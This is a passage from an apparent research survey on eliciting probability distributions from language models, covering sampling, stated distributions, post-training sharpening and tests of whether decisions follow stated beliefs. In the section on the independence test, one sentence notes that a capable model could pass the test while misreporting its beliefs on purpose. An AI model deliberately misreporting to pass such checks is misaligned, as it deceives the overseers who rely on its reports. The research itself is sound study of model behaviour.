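GPT-4o-mini behaved almost exactly like a model that scales up the data. GPT-4o avoided predicting 0 heads, so its chains could leave that end but not the other. Cui and Yu attribute this result to the procedure as well, even though it barely depended on where the chains started. The two Claude models and Llama passed the test, and none produced the two peaks that Zhu and Griffiths had reported. Cui and Yu did not test GPT-4 Turbo, so it is unclear whether its coin result has the same cause as GPT-4o-mini's.

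In the lifespan task, all six models gave similar distributions from every start, which Cui and Yu interpret as evidence of random draws. But a model that makes no random choices could produce the same result. Suppose it always answers 80 for men up to 75, and their current age plus 5 for older men. The starting age stops affecting its chain within a few steps, and over 90% of its final answers are exactly 80. The little spread that remains comes from the ages that the program draws. If a chain's results depend on the starting value, the chain is not sampling from a prior, but the test can't confirm that a chain is sampling from one.

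A more direct check is to repeat the prompt for one age a few hundred times and compare the model's answers with the posterior given that age, computed from the recovered prior. With the invented prior above, about 29% of the answers for a 30-year-old should be 50. If every answer is 80, the model is giving its best estimate, and the chain's spread does not represent its uncertainty.

### Results on newer models

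Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, applied the method to 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2. They used the Trust Game, in which one player sends part of a sum of money to another, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. The unknown quantity is the share returned. Each prompt gave the results of five earlier rounds and asked what share to expect in the next one.

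Yan and colleagues ran 270 chains of 30 steps for each model, starting from nine values between 0.1 and 0.9. They checked convergence with the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares variation between chains with variation within them. The chains typically converged within 20 steps for all the models. Because the chains converged from different starting values, the models also passed a version of Cui and Yu's test.

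The recovered priors differed considerably between models. In experiments with people, the second player returns 37% of the money on average, with a standard deviation of 11 points. GPT-4.1's prior came closest to this distribution, those of GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast put more weight on smaller returns, and some, such as Qwen2.5 72B's, had two peaks. GPT-4.1's average also varied from 30% to 45% depending on the persona given to the first player, such as a doctor or Elon Musk, so a recovered prior is specific to the prompt as well as the model.

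Yan and colleagues repeated for GPT-4.1 the kind of check that had been inconclusive for causal judgments. They had the model play the second player after seeing one earlier round, and predicted its choices from three priors. The prediction error was 0.119 with the recovered prior, 0.127 with the human prior and 0.161 with a uniform prior. The recovered prior beat the uniform one more clearly than in the causal task, but the human prior did almost as well. The check also depends on the assumption that the share GPT-4.1 returns as a player follows from the share it expects others to return, and a generous player may well expect others to be stingy.

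Yan and colleagues describe the model's answer as its posterior mean, but the derivation requires a random draw from the posterior. Suppose a model's prior is a beta distribution with the same mean (0.372) and standard deviation (0.114) as the human data. If the model always reported its exact posterior mean, the chain would have the right mean, but its standard deviation would be only about 0.078. The chain would still stop depending on its starting value and pass the Gelman–Rubin check. The center of a prior recovered this way is therefore more reliable than its width.

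### Large Language Gibbs

In iterated learning, the researcher has to supply a likelihood that the model may not share. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (Choi, Gouk and Whitammer, 2026) avoids this by having the model make every draw. The method describes several variables at once, such as a cake's type, oven temperature and baking time.

The model first fills in a value for each variable. The program then picks one variable at random, such as the baking time, lists the values of the others in random order, and prompts the model for a new baking time that fits them. It repeats this many times, discards the early results, and saves the full set of values at regular intervals. The saved sets approximate a joint distribution over the variables, which shows, for example, how much longer the model predicts a fruit cake will take than a sponge.

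However, the model's answers may not fit any joint distribution. Suppose a model estimates that 80% of large cakes and 20% of small ones take over 45 minutes. The odds of taking that long are 4 to 1 for large cakes and 1 to 4 for small ones, a ratio of 16. When the question is reversed, the model estimates that 60% of the cakes that take over 45 minutes are large, as are 40% of the quicker ones, which gives a ratio of 2.25. The two ratios are equal in any joint distribution, so these answers contradict each other. The chain still settles on a single distribution as long as every value always has some probability, but Choi and colleagues describe that distribution as a compromise between the model's answers. A researcher can measure the contradiction for any pair of yes-or-no variables by asking in both directions and comparing the ratios.

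Choi and colleagues tested the method on models with up to 32 billion parameters. In one test, base models judged whether proposed answers to factual and mathematical questions were true, with 64 judgments in each chain. The most frequent judgment was correct for 74% to 89% of the answers, depending on the model and the questions. When the models made the same judgments one after another in random order, without revising them, accuracy was 71% to 80%. Repeated revision therefore made the judgments more accurate, but a more accurate distribution does not necessarily reflect what the model expected more faithfully.

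Choi and colleagues offer two variants for instruction-tuned models, whose probabilities may be distorted. In both, the program proposes a random new value for one variable. One variant, Barker Gibbs, asks the model whether the old or new value is more plausible. If the new value is three times as probable as the old one, the model should choose it 75% of the time. A model that answers deterministically, always choosing the more plausible value, will push the chain toward the most probable values, as in the lifespan example.

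Gambling Gibbs moves the randomness out of the model. The program draws a random price between $0 and $100 and asks whether the model would pay it for a bet that returns $100 if the new value is the more plausible one. If the new value is three times as probable as the current one, the model should accept any price below $75, so a fixed rule for accepting bets can produce the right proportions. However, the wording does not quite match this rule, because a model that is certain the new value is more plausible should pay any price below $100, even if the difference is small.

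When Choi and colleagues tried the bets on Llama 3.1 8B, the model seemed to accept or reject them at random. A larger model that reasoned before answering did better, because it tried to calculate the ratio of the two probabilities. It could try this because the prompt named the target distribution, whereas a question about cakes would not name one.

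## Why the three readouts disagree

Repeated sampling and chains of predictions both need a model that varies its answers when it is uncertain. Many instruction-tuned models don't vary their answers this way, yet they can write out a sensible distribution for the same question. Jang and colleagues compared the stated, token and sampled distributions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and tried to explain the differences by how developers train such models.

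### GPT-4o on a 70/30 target

The prompt told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%, one answer per call. All 200 calls returned A. When the researchers swapped the two probabilities, all 200 returned B, so the model used the instruction only to pick the likelier option. Another target distribution gave 1 and 5 a probability of 50% each and ruled out 2, 3 and 4. GPT-4o answered 1 every time, so it avoided the excluded answers but did not split its answers between 1 and 5.

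When asked to write out the probabilities for the 70/30 target in a single call, GPT-4o gave 0.70 and 0.30. Jang and colleagues scored such descriptions by having a program draw 200 values from them. For this target, the draws had a total variation distance of 0.01 from the correct distribution. Chance alone produces a distance of about 0.03 with 200 draws, so the description could hardly have scored better.

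The token distribution agreed with the counts, and the stated distribution differed from both. The researchers measured the gap between the two most probable answers in nats, the unit for natural logarithms of probabilities. A gap of 1 nat means that one answer is about 2.7 times as probable as the other. For the 70/30 target, the gap was 14.75 nats, which makes A about 2.5 million times as probable as B. For a target with three options, the gap was 3.75 nats, or about 43 to 1, and the top two answers made up 98% and 2% of 200 calls.

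Without any instruction about probabilities, the gap between A and B was 6.5 nats. Telling the model that B should appear 30% of the time thus made B less likely than saying nothing did. Other prompt changes didn't help much either. Naming the bias and telling the model to counteract it lowered the distance for the 70/30 target from 0.30 to 0.125, but raised it for a target with two peaks from 0.60 to 0.78.

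### Why a higher temperature does not help

Raising the temperature flattens the token probabilities, so it seems an obvious remedy. If $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the model's scores for the two answers and $T$ is the temperature, the ratio of their probabilities is

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = e^{(z_A - z_B)/T}$$

For this ratio to equal 0.7/0.3, the temperature has to be

$$T = \frac{z_A - z_B}{\ln(0.7/0.3)} = \frac{14.75}{0.847} \approx 17.4$$

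A gap of exactly 14 nats would still require a temperature of about 17. The maximum in OpenAI's interface is 2, and at that temperature A is still about 1,600 times as probable as B.

Removing the limit would not solve the problem, because temperature affects every token in the vocabulary. Suppose 100,000 unrelated tokens each score 30 nats below A. At a temperature of 1, they practically never appear. At 17.4, each is about 18% as probable as A, so together they are nearly 18,000 times as probable as A, and almost every reply would begin with one of them.

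The temperature needed also depends on the target distribution. The three-option target would need a temperature of about 7, and one with five unequal options would need at least 56. A researcher would therefore have to know the distribution already to choose the temperature that reproduces it.

### What post-training changes

Jang and colleagues compared three models before and after post-training, the training that turns a base model into an instruction-tuned one. They used five targets: two fair ones (a coin and the numbers 1 to 5), the 70/30 split, and two uneven targets with five options. After post-training, the mean distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. The one clear exception was Llama on the 70/30 target, where the instruction-tuned version was nearly exact, with a distance of 0.02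 compared with 0.15 for its base model.

The OLMo-2 models allow a closer look because their developers released a version saved after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example answers, preference training teaches it to favor answers that a judge preferred, and the final stage rewards answers that a program can verify as correct. The table's two reference rows are calculated from the five targets and don't describe an actual model.

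| Source of the answers | Mean distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Reference: every option equally often | 0.180 |
| OLMo-2 base model | 0.236 |
| OLMo-2 after supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| OLMo-2 after preference training | 0.411 |
| OLMo-2 after training with verifiable rewards | 0.442 |
| Qwen2.5 base model | 0.203 |
| Qwen2.5 after further pretraining, mostly on code | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5 after instruction tuning | 0.540 |
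| Reference: the likeliest option every time | 0.540 |

The distance grew at every stage of OLMo-2's training. Additional training in general is not the cause, because further pretraining on trillions of tokens without instructions did not make Qwen2.5 worse. But each OLMo-2 stage builds on the previous one, so the figures don't show what preference training would have done by itself.

The base models had an advantage in the comparison, because their prompts included three worked examples and those of the instruction-tuned models did not. A further experiment removed it. The researchers took the difference between the weights of the two versions, added a fraction $\alpha$ of it to the base model, and kept the prompt fixed:

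$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

For Qwen2.5, the mean distance rose from 0.198 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.459 at $\alpha = 1$, which is the released instruction-tuned model, and to 0.519 at $\alpha = 1.25$. The average probability of the top answer at these three settings rose from 0.59 to 0.85 to 0.95. OLMo-2's supervised fine-tuning produced a smaller change in the same direction. The released Qwen2.5 model did somewhat worse with its usual chat format, at 0.540, but the change in weights accounts for most of the difference.

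This is good evidence that post-training concentrates the probabilities, but weaker evidence that base models draw from the right distribution. A program that ignored the instructions and picked every option equally often would have an average distance of 0.18, slightly better than all four base models. On the more lopsided of the two uneven targets, that program's distance would be 0.30, and the three base models in the first comparison scored 0.30 to 0.36. They did better on the 70/30 target, where Mistral's base model came within 0.03. So the spread in a base model's answers can be partly noise and may not reflect what the model expects.

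On the same five targets, the mean distance was 0.52 for GPT-4o, 0.29 for GPT-5.4, and between 0.35 and 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B. When the five newer models wrote lists of 20 values instead, every distance was 0.05 or less.

### When the answer is not in the prompt

With an artificial target, the prompt already contains the probabilities. A model can describe the distribution by copying them, so an almost perfect score isn't evidence of what the model knows. Jang and colleagues ran a stronger test with 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, each with five ordered answers, and left the results out of the prompts.

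To get the sampled distribution, the researchers had GPT-4o answer each question as 100 different people, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party, and pooled the answers. To get the stated distribution, they had it write the percentages for the whole population in one call. The average distance from the real responses was 0.46 for the pooled answers and 0.22 for the stated percentages. Matching the simulated people to each survey's actual respondents didn't improve the pooled answers, whose average distance was then 0.48.

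The pooled answers varied little because each simulated person usually gave the same answer when a question was repeated. Of 100 person-question pairs, each run 50 times, 57 produced the same answer every time. Pooled answers can be inaccurate even when the model's underlying probabilities are accurate. Suppose 60% of every demographic group agree with a statement and 40% disagree. If a model assigned exactly these probabilities but always gave the likelier answer, it would reply "agree" for all 100 people, and the pooled answers would be 0.40 from the truth.

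The survey results fit this explanation. If missing knowledge caused the errors in the pooled answers, those errors should be largest on the questions where GPT-4o's stated percentages are also least accurate, but the correlation between the two errors was 0.008. Even on the 25 questions where the stated percentages were least accurate, they were closer to the real percentages than the pooled answers were, with an error of 0.34 compared with 0.49.

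GPT-4o may have been trained on some of Pew's published results. Recalled percentages are still a legitimate part of the model's subjective distribution, but its advantage when describing a distribution could shrink on questions that no one has surveyed.

The stated distribution's accuracy also does not prove that it describes the model better. Testing that requires comparing two readouts of the same model. In Qwen3-8B, the distance between the pooled answers and the model's own stated distribution was 0.51. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, reworded the question and moved the description of the person within the prompt, the distance fell to 0.29. In Qwen2.5 7B, it fell from 0.56 to 0.38.

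Part of that improvement may come from a preference for options in certain positions, which shuffling turns into spread across the answers. But the new answers were closer to the stated distribution than to a uniform one, which is evidence against this explanation. GPT-4o's simulated Democrats and Republicans also differed in the right direction on 19 of 25 questions, up from 16, though a gain of three questions is too small to settle the matter.

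### Prompts that ask different questions

Some disagreements arise because the readouts come from different questions. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) had models predict how people label texts, for example whether a post is hate speech. They got the stated distribution by asking what share of annotators would say yes, and the sampled one by asking ten times for the most likely label.

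If 60% of annotators consider a post hateful, the correct reply to the sampling prompt is "hateful" all ten times, so the count is a poor estimate of the share. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 or 0.7 further reduced the variation among replies.

Which readout does better depends on what is being measured. In 120 comparisons that differed only in the readout, stated distributions were closer to the human shares 92.5% of the time on randomly chosen texts and 98.3% of the time on texts that divided the annotators. They were better at finding the majority label in only 28.3% of comparisons. These results favor asking for the share to learn how divided people are, and sampling to get one label per text.

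The prompts can also differ in the information they contain. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared stated and sampled distributions on nine tasks based on economic games and a personality survey. For the stated distribution, the model described the whole population at once. For the sampled distribution in one task, the model read only the rules of a game and chose a move, so every call for that game used the same prompt. In another task, it guessed a person's age from their personality scores, so the prompt changed from call to call.

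The table gives the Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and the human data. Moves in the games are on a scale from 0 to 100, and ages are in years.

| Model | Game, sampled | Game, stated | Age, sampled | Age, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.5 | 9.7 | 4.0 | 9.9 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 32.3 | 5.2 | 15.7 |

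All 13 general-purpose models with both results did better on the game when they stated the distribution. On age, 11 of the 13 did better when sampled, likely because the personality scores supplied the variation. A model that gives one fixed answer per prompt still produces a spread of ages if each prompt describes a different person, but in the game it has to produce the variation itself.

Centaur-70B, however, was trained on human responses in psychology experiments, and its sampled distributions were better than its stated ones on all nine tasks. It ranked second among the models when sampled and last when stating distributions. Across the tasks, its sampled answers had 93% of the standard deviation of the human answers, compared with 53% to 70% for the leading general-purpose models.

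Huang and colleagues conclude that models trained on behavioral data tend to do better when sampled than when asked to state a distribution, but their figures clearly support this only for Centaur. For the other three such models, the stated distribution was closer on four to six of the nine tasks. Centaur answered only 38% of a set of four-option economics questions correctly, so its poor stated distributions may partly reflect a general weakness at answering questions.

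### One answer or a whole list

The number of answers in a reply can matter as much as the question. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for lists of different lengths and pooled 40 lists of each length. The distance from the 70/30 target was 0.30 with one value per list, as in ordinary sampling, and 0.06 with two. A target with five unequal options needed longer lists. Its distance fell from 0.50 with one value to 0.20 with five and 0.01 with ten. A single list of ten can match the 70/30 target by containing seven As and three Bs, but a one-value list can contain only one of the options.

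Models reach the right proportions within a list in different ways. In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for hundreds of numbers from a given distribution and recorded the token probabilities before each number. One distribution gave 4 a probability of 20% and every other number from 1 to 9 a probability of 10%.

In "D-models" (for deterministic), such as Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, the next number usually had a probability above 0.9, whichever number it was. In "E-models" (for exploratory), such as Mistral Small and Gemma 2, the probabilities before each number were closer to the target. The published distances are averages per option, which are smaller than total variation distances. After conversion, they are:

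| Type of model | Token probabilities at each step | Finished list |
|---|---|---|
| D-models | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| E-models | 0.43 | 0.14 |

The finished lists are about equally good, but a D-model's token probabilities at any one step are far from the target. A D-model listing baking times for cakes might assign 99% probability to "40" after "30, 35, 35", even if only a fifth of its finished list is 40s. A researcher who read the token distribution at that point would mistake the model's certainty about the next item in the list for certainty about how long cakes take to bake.

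It is unclear how D-models produce the right proportions. Gu and colleagues tested whether these models raise the probability of numbers that have appeared too rarely, but found correlations below 0.1. They suggest that the models plan the whole list, but they haven't yet tested this.

GPT-4o counted as an E-model in this study, yet in the 70/30 test it was almost certain of a single answer. The two types therefore describe how a model writes lists, and may not predict how it responds when asked for a single answer. Raising the temperature also flattened the token probabilities of E-models much more than those of D-models, as the calculation with a 14-nat gap suggests.

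### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning often determines a sampled answer before the model writes it, and it can also change the distribution a model states. Ni and colleagues found that, on texts annotators disagreed about, asking ordinary instruction-tuned models to reason step by step improved their stated shares in 70% of comparisons. Models trained to reason on problems with verifiable answers beat the ordinary models in only 18% of comparisons, and making them reason longer rarely helped.

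To find out why, the researchers read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary one, gave different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's reasoning treated the labeling guidelines as rules that everyone would apply in the same way, while V3's took into account people with different backgrounds. Reasoning toward one correct label would be expected to produce a predicted share close to 0% or 100%.

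Reasoning about the random draw didn't bring GPT-4o's samples closer to the distribution it described. Jang and colleagues told the model to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and use it to choose an answer. For the 70/30 target, any number up to 0.70 meant A. The model's numbers ranged from 0.23 to 0.65, so it answered A every time even though it followed the procedure correctly. For one target with five options, the answer matched the number the model had just written in only 20% of replies.

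### How to recognize each cause

Suppose a model states quantiles for a cake's baking time that run from 24 to 60 minutes, with a median of 35, but answers 35 in all 200 calls. A researcher can look for the cause by changing one part of the procedure at a time.

| Possible cause | What to change | Sign of this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | Still ask for one number, but for the time that 95% of the recipes stay below | The answers move from 35 to about 60 |
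| Sharpening by post-training | Give the base model and the instruction-tuned model the same unfinished recipe | The base model spreads its probability over several times, and the tuned model does not |
| Answer format | Ask for the times of ten random recipes in one reply | The times spread out like the stated distribution |
| Prior reasoning | Repeat the stated and sampled readouts without reasoning | The two distributions move closer together |

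The three readouts can disagree because their prompts pose different questions. It helps to write down how someone who knew the distribution exactly would answer each prompt. If those answers differ, the readouts should differ too, and the disagreement is not a fault in the model. The question about the 95% quantile then checks that a single number can convey the upper tail when the prompt calls for it.

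An unfinished recipe is a better test for sharpening than a question because it doesn't invite a best estimate. The base model and the chat model must receive exactly the same text, including any chat formatting. The test requires the base model's weights, which the makers of most closed models don't provide. A large gap in log probability between the top two answers is a weaker sign of sharpening, since a model that is rightly certain also has one.

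**Answer format.** The list of ten only tests whether the number of slots matters, and it doesn't replace ten separate calls. If all ten entries are 35, the format is probably not why the other times are missing.

**Prior reasoning.** Token probabilities can also show whether the variation comes from the reasoning. It does if the final number has a probability near 1 within each reply but differs between replies. In the example all 200 replies agree, so reasoning could explain the disagreement between readouts only if it leads to 35 every time. Turning reasoning off would show whether it does.

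Several signs can appear together. When GPT-4o gave single answers on the 70/30 target, the gap between the tokens was very large, and the proportions became nearly correct once a reply had room for two values. These causes may not explain the whole difference. In the Pew questions, varying the prompts removed about 43% of the distance between Qwen3-8B's pooled answers and its stated distribution, and about a third for Qwen2.5. If two readouts still differ after such changes, the model's answers are inconsistent, and the researcher needs other evidence, such as the model's choices, to decide between them.

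## Testing whether the model acts on the distribution

A model can write out a distribution for a cake's baking time and still ignore it when deciding how long to reserve the oven. Training can change the probabilities a model writes down without changing how it decides. Accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the distribution either, because a model may repeat well-calibrated figures from a reference work but decide on other grounds, or act consistently on a mistaken expectation. To test whether a distribution guides the model, a researcher has to compare it with the model's decisions, its predictions and the probabilities it gives to related events.

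### What a decision reveals beyond the stated probability

Suppose a model's stated probability that a patient is ill contains everything the model expects about the illness. If two patients have the same stated probability, any difference in how the model treats them must then come from chance or from something unrelated to whether they are ill. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* turns this into a test. If $p$ is the stated probability, $a$ the model's action and $\theta$ the patient's true state, then

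$$\Pr(\theta \mid p, a) = \Pr(\theta \mid p)$$

In other words, someone who already knows the stated probability should learn nothing more about the illness from the model's action. Statisticians call this conditional independence. In an invented example, a model gives 200 patients a probability of 0.3 and decides in separate conversations which of them to treat:

| Decision | Patients | Actually ill | Share ill |
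|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 80 | 36 | 45% |
| Do not treat | 120 | 24 | 20% |
| All | 200 | 60 | 30% |

The stated probability of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole, but it did not reflect everything the model believed. If it had, the share of ill patients would have been about the same in both rows. When it decided, the model must have used something in the records that the stated probability left out, such as an abnormal heart tracing.

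The size of the gap matters too. Predicting 0.3 for every patient gives a mean squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210. Predicting 0.45 for the treated patients and 0.20 for the others lowers it by about 7%, to 0.195.

The model can pass this test even if its stated probability is inaccurate. If half the patients in both rows had been ill, it would have passed, even though 0.3 would have been far too low. The test also makes no assumption about how the model weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm, and it allows for some randomness in the decisions.

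The test assumes that the model's preferences depend only on the action and the patient's true state. Without this assumption, any pattern of decisions would be compatible with any belief. But suppose a model treats older patients more readily to follow a guideline, not because it considers them more likely to be ill. If older patients are ill more often, the model fails the test. The paper acknowledges that behavior alone cannot separate such a preference from a belief, and counts both as belief.

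A second condition is that the decisions shift with the stated probability, so that a model treats more patients at 0.6 than at 0.3. This condition is needed because a model that picked both its probabilities and its actions at random would pass the independence test. If a model's answers meet both conditions, they could have come from a roughly rational decision maker who holds the stated probabilities. Meeting them doesn't prove that the model holds those probabilities, since a sufficiently capable model could pass while misreporting on purpose.

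The experiment covered four diagnoses. The data for structural heart disease and diabetes came from real patients, and the data for fever and colic in children came from probability models built by a pediatric expert. The language models were tested on 200 cases of each, with five repetitions. They stated the probability of the condition in one conversation and chose in another whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The table shows how much adding the decision to the stated probability improved predictions of whether the patient had the condition, averaged over the four tasks.

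| Model | Improvement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |

A formal test rejected independence for all 16 combinations of model and task. A rejection does not imply a large effect, since for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, adding the decision improved the predictions by 0.00%. The improvement was largest for heart disease, at 16% on average, and smallest for fever, at 2%. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not change the conclusion. The models did better on the second condition. Decisions clearly moved with the stated probability in nine combinations, and only Llama on fever clearly violated the condition.

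To run the test on baking times, a researcher needs a few hundred recipes with known times and leaves those times out of the prompts. For each recipe, the model states the probability that the cake takes more than 45 minutes and decides in a new conversation whether to reserve the oven for an hour. Among recipes with similar stated probabilities, the ones it reserved the oven for should not take longer than the others. The experiment covered only yes-or-no events, but a full distribution gives a probability for every cutoff, so the researcher can repeat the test at 30 and 60 minutes.

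### One belief behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat every answer, including the stated probability, as an imperfect measurement of one hidden number. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had the higher average result.

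For each case, the models answered 16 separate prompts: one for a numerical probability, two for multiple-choice judgments of likelihood and 13 for yes-or-no decisions. Twelve of the decisions used three framings that should lead to the same choices. For example, one prompt told the model to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. A second offered a bet that gained four points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise, and a third counted a missed case as four times as bad as an unnecessary screening.

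The hidden number $z$ lies between 0 and 1, and the stated probability scatters around it. For each decision $j$, the probability of a yes depends on $z$ through

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j = \text{yes} \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(z) = \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

Here $\beta_j$ is positive, so a yes becomes more likely as $z$ rises. With invented values of $\alpha_j = 2.77$ and $\beta_j = 2$, the probability of a yes is 50% when $z$ is 0.20 and about 75% when $z$ is 0.30. Smolin and Wilder estimated $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ from some of the cases. For each new case, they inferred $z$ from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the others.

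The measure of success was concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5, and the highly capable models reached 0.8 to 0.95. Less capable models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number for each case didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive value of all the other answers together, so it was a good substitute for them. This share counts only concordance above the chance level of 0.5. If all the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. For weak models, the other answers together had less predictive value, and the stated probability had a much smaller share of it.

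Weak models also used different cutoffs in the three framings, often requiring a higher $z$ to accept a bet than to take the equivalent decision in another framing. The strongest models showed little of this difference. A weak model's probabilities may therefore rank patients sensibly even if its decisions don't treat a stated 0.3 as a probability of 0.3.

The prompts made this consistency easier to achieve. All of them told the model to reason first, and 12 of the 13 decisions came with a probability threshold, betting odds or relative costs. A model given such a prompt will probably estimate the probability in its reasoning and then apply the rule. The results are good evidence that strong models reach similar estimates in separate conversations, but weaker evidence that the models rely on such an estimate when the prompt doesn't call for one, because only one decision in each domain didn't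 specify a rule.

To examine how reasoning changes the belief, Smolin and Wilder also had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each of 30 cases five times, and separately sampled five probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variance in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the five pieces of reasoning. A stated probability and a decision can therefore disagree just because they followed different reasoning. To find out what guided a particular decision, a researcher should ask for the probability after the same reasoning text.

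### Where the two studies differ

The studies share an author, Bryan Wilder, and both find that stated probabilities are informative about behavior, usually more so in stronger models. They interpret the stated probability differently. The independence test assumes it captures the model's whole belief, so a model can fail the test just because it reports its belief noisily.

Suppose a model correctly expects a 20% chance of illness for some patients and a 40% chance for others, but by chance reports 0.3 for some patients from each group. If it treats only the patients it considers more likely to be ill, then among those for whom it reported 0.3, 40% of the treated patients and 20% of the untreated patients turn out to be ill. The test rejects the reported 0.3 even though the model acted on a single belief throughout.

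When Smolin and Wilder checked for independence with $z$ inferred from all 16 answers, the remaining dependence was below 5% for highly capable models. Noise in single reports could explain why the first study found independence violated everywhere. But the answers used to infer $z$ included the decision being tested, which makes the check easier to pass. The 5% is also relative to the outcome's frequency, so it isn't comparable with the improvements in squared error.

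The independence test needs cases with known outcomes, while researchers can infer the hidden number for events that haven't happened yet. But the independence test can reveal information about the outcome that the stated probability lacks, even if the model's answers all look consistent with one another.

### The prior behind a model's predictions

A model's stated distribution can also be compared with its predictions. *AutoElicit* elicits priors from a language model on the coefficients of a linear model, which determine how much each feature of a patient raises or lowers the prediction. The paper then checks whether GPT-3.5 Turbo uses the same priors when it makes predictions itself.

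Suppose a model predicts 35 minutes for a cake in a 20 cm tin and 45 minutes for one in a 25 cm tin. The slope of the line through these predictions is 2 minutes per centimeter. With other wordings of the prompt, the slope might be 1.6 or 2.3, and the distribution of these slopes is an estimate of the model's in-context prior for the effect of tin size. The researcher can compare this estimate with the distribution the model states when asked about the slope directly.

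In the experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to make predictions as a linear model would, without seeing any real data. It did this for 25 randomly generated sets of features at a time, five times for each of 100 task descriptions. A linear model fitted to each batch recovered the coefficients that the predictions implied:

$$\hat{y} = \varphi_0 + \varphi_1 x_1 + \dots + \varphi_k x_k$$

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, $\hat{y}$ is the logit of the predicted probability. The predictions on the real medical tasks were close to linear, so the fitted coefficients describe them well.

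The recovered in-context priors differed from the stated ones on all five medical tasks. The energy statistic, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1, ranged from 0.15 for thyroid disease to 0.39 for urinary tract infections. The in-context priors were less informative because they were often centered near zero, as if the features had little effect on the outcome. According to *AutoElicit*, the stated priors may misrepresent the model's knowledge, or the model may have the knowledge but fail to use it when predicting. The paper favors the second explanation because the in-context priors were so often centered near zero.

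Some of the difference may come from the method. The spread of the fitted slopes measures how much the predictions vary between batches and wordings, so the centers are easier to interpret than the widths. The same is true of the priors recovered from chains of predictions.

The paper then added real examples to the prompt, recovered the coefficients again, and compared them with the posterior calculated by applying Bayes's rule to the in-context prior. The two agreed for diabetes but not for heart disease. For breast cancer and thyroid disease, the predictions were no longer linear enough to make the comparison.

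Newer models update more reliably than GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to identify fictional proteins from experimental results, and gave them the prior and all the necessary probabilities in the prompt. Models without reasoning deviated far from Bayes's rule, while recent reasoning models calculated the posterior almost exactly. The experiment mainly tests calculation, because the models didn't have to supply their own prior.

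A second task, based on Twenty Questions, used the models' own judgments of how likely each answer was for each animal. When Gemma 4 31B used reasoning, its updates were mostly consistent with those judgments over up to 10 questions. The inconsistent updating reported in *AutoElicit* may therefore not occur in current reasoning models, but Filbry and colleagues did not compare stated priors with the priors implied by the models' predictions.

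### Simple coherence checks

Some checks need neither decisions nor known outcomes. A researcher can ask for the probabilities of related events in separate conversations and see whether they fit together. For a cake's baking time:

| Rule | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| Outcomes that cover every possibility sum to 1 | Up to 45 minutes: 0.6; over 45 minutes: 0.5 |
| A broader event is at least as likely as a narrower one | Over 45 minutes: 0.30; over 60 minutes: 0.35 |
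| The same event has the same probability in other words | Over 60 minutes: 0.20; more than an hour: 0.15 |
| Conditional probabilities average to the overall one | Over 45 minutes: 0.6 for large cakes, 0.2 for small ones, 0.7 for all |

Anyone who treated such probabilities as fair prices would lose money. In the first row, a ticket that pays $1 if the cake takes up to 45 minutes would cost $0.60, and one that pays $1 if it takes longer would cost $0.50. The buyer of both pays $1.10 and always gets back $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and one exists exactly when the probabilities break the rules of probability.

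Early tests found many violations of the rules of probability. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) reported systematic deviations similar to those of people. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured the size of such violations in 15 newer models. The models saw 60 days of a stock's returns and gave the probability that the next day's return would fall within various ranges, one range per conversation. In one case, a model gave two neighboring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 but the combined range 0.8167, about 0.033 more than their sum.

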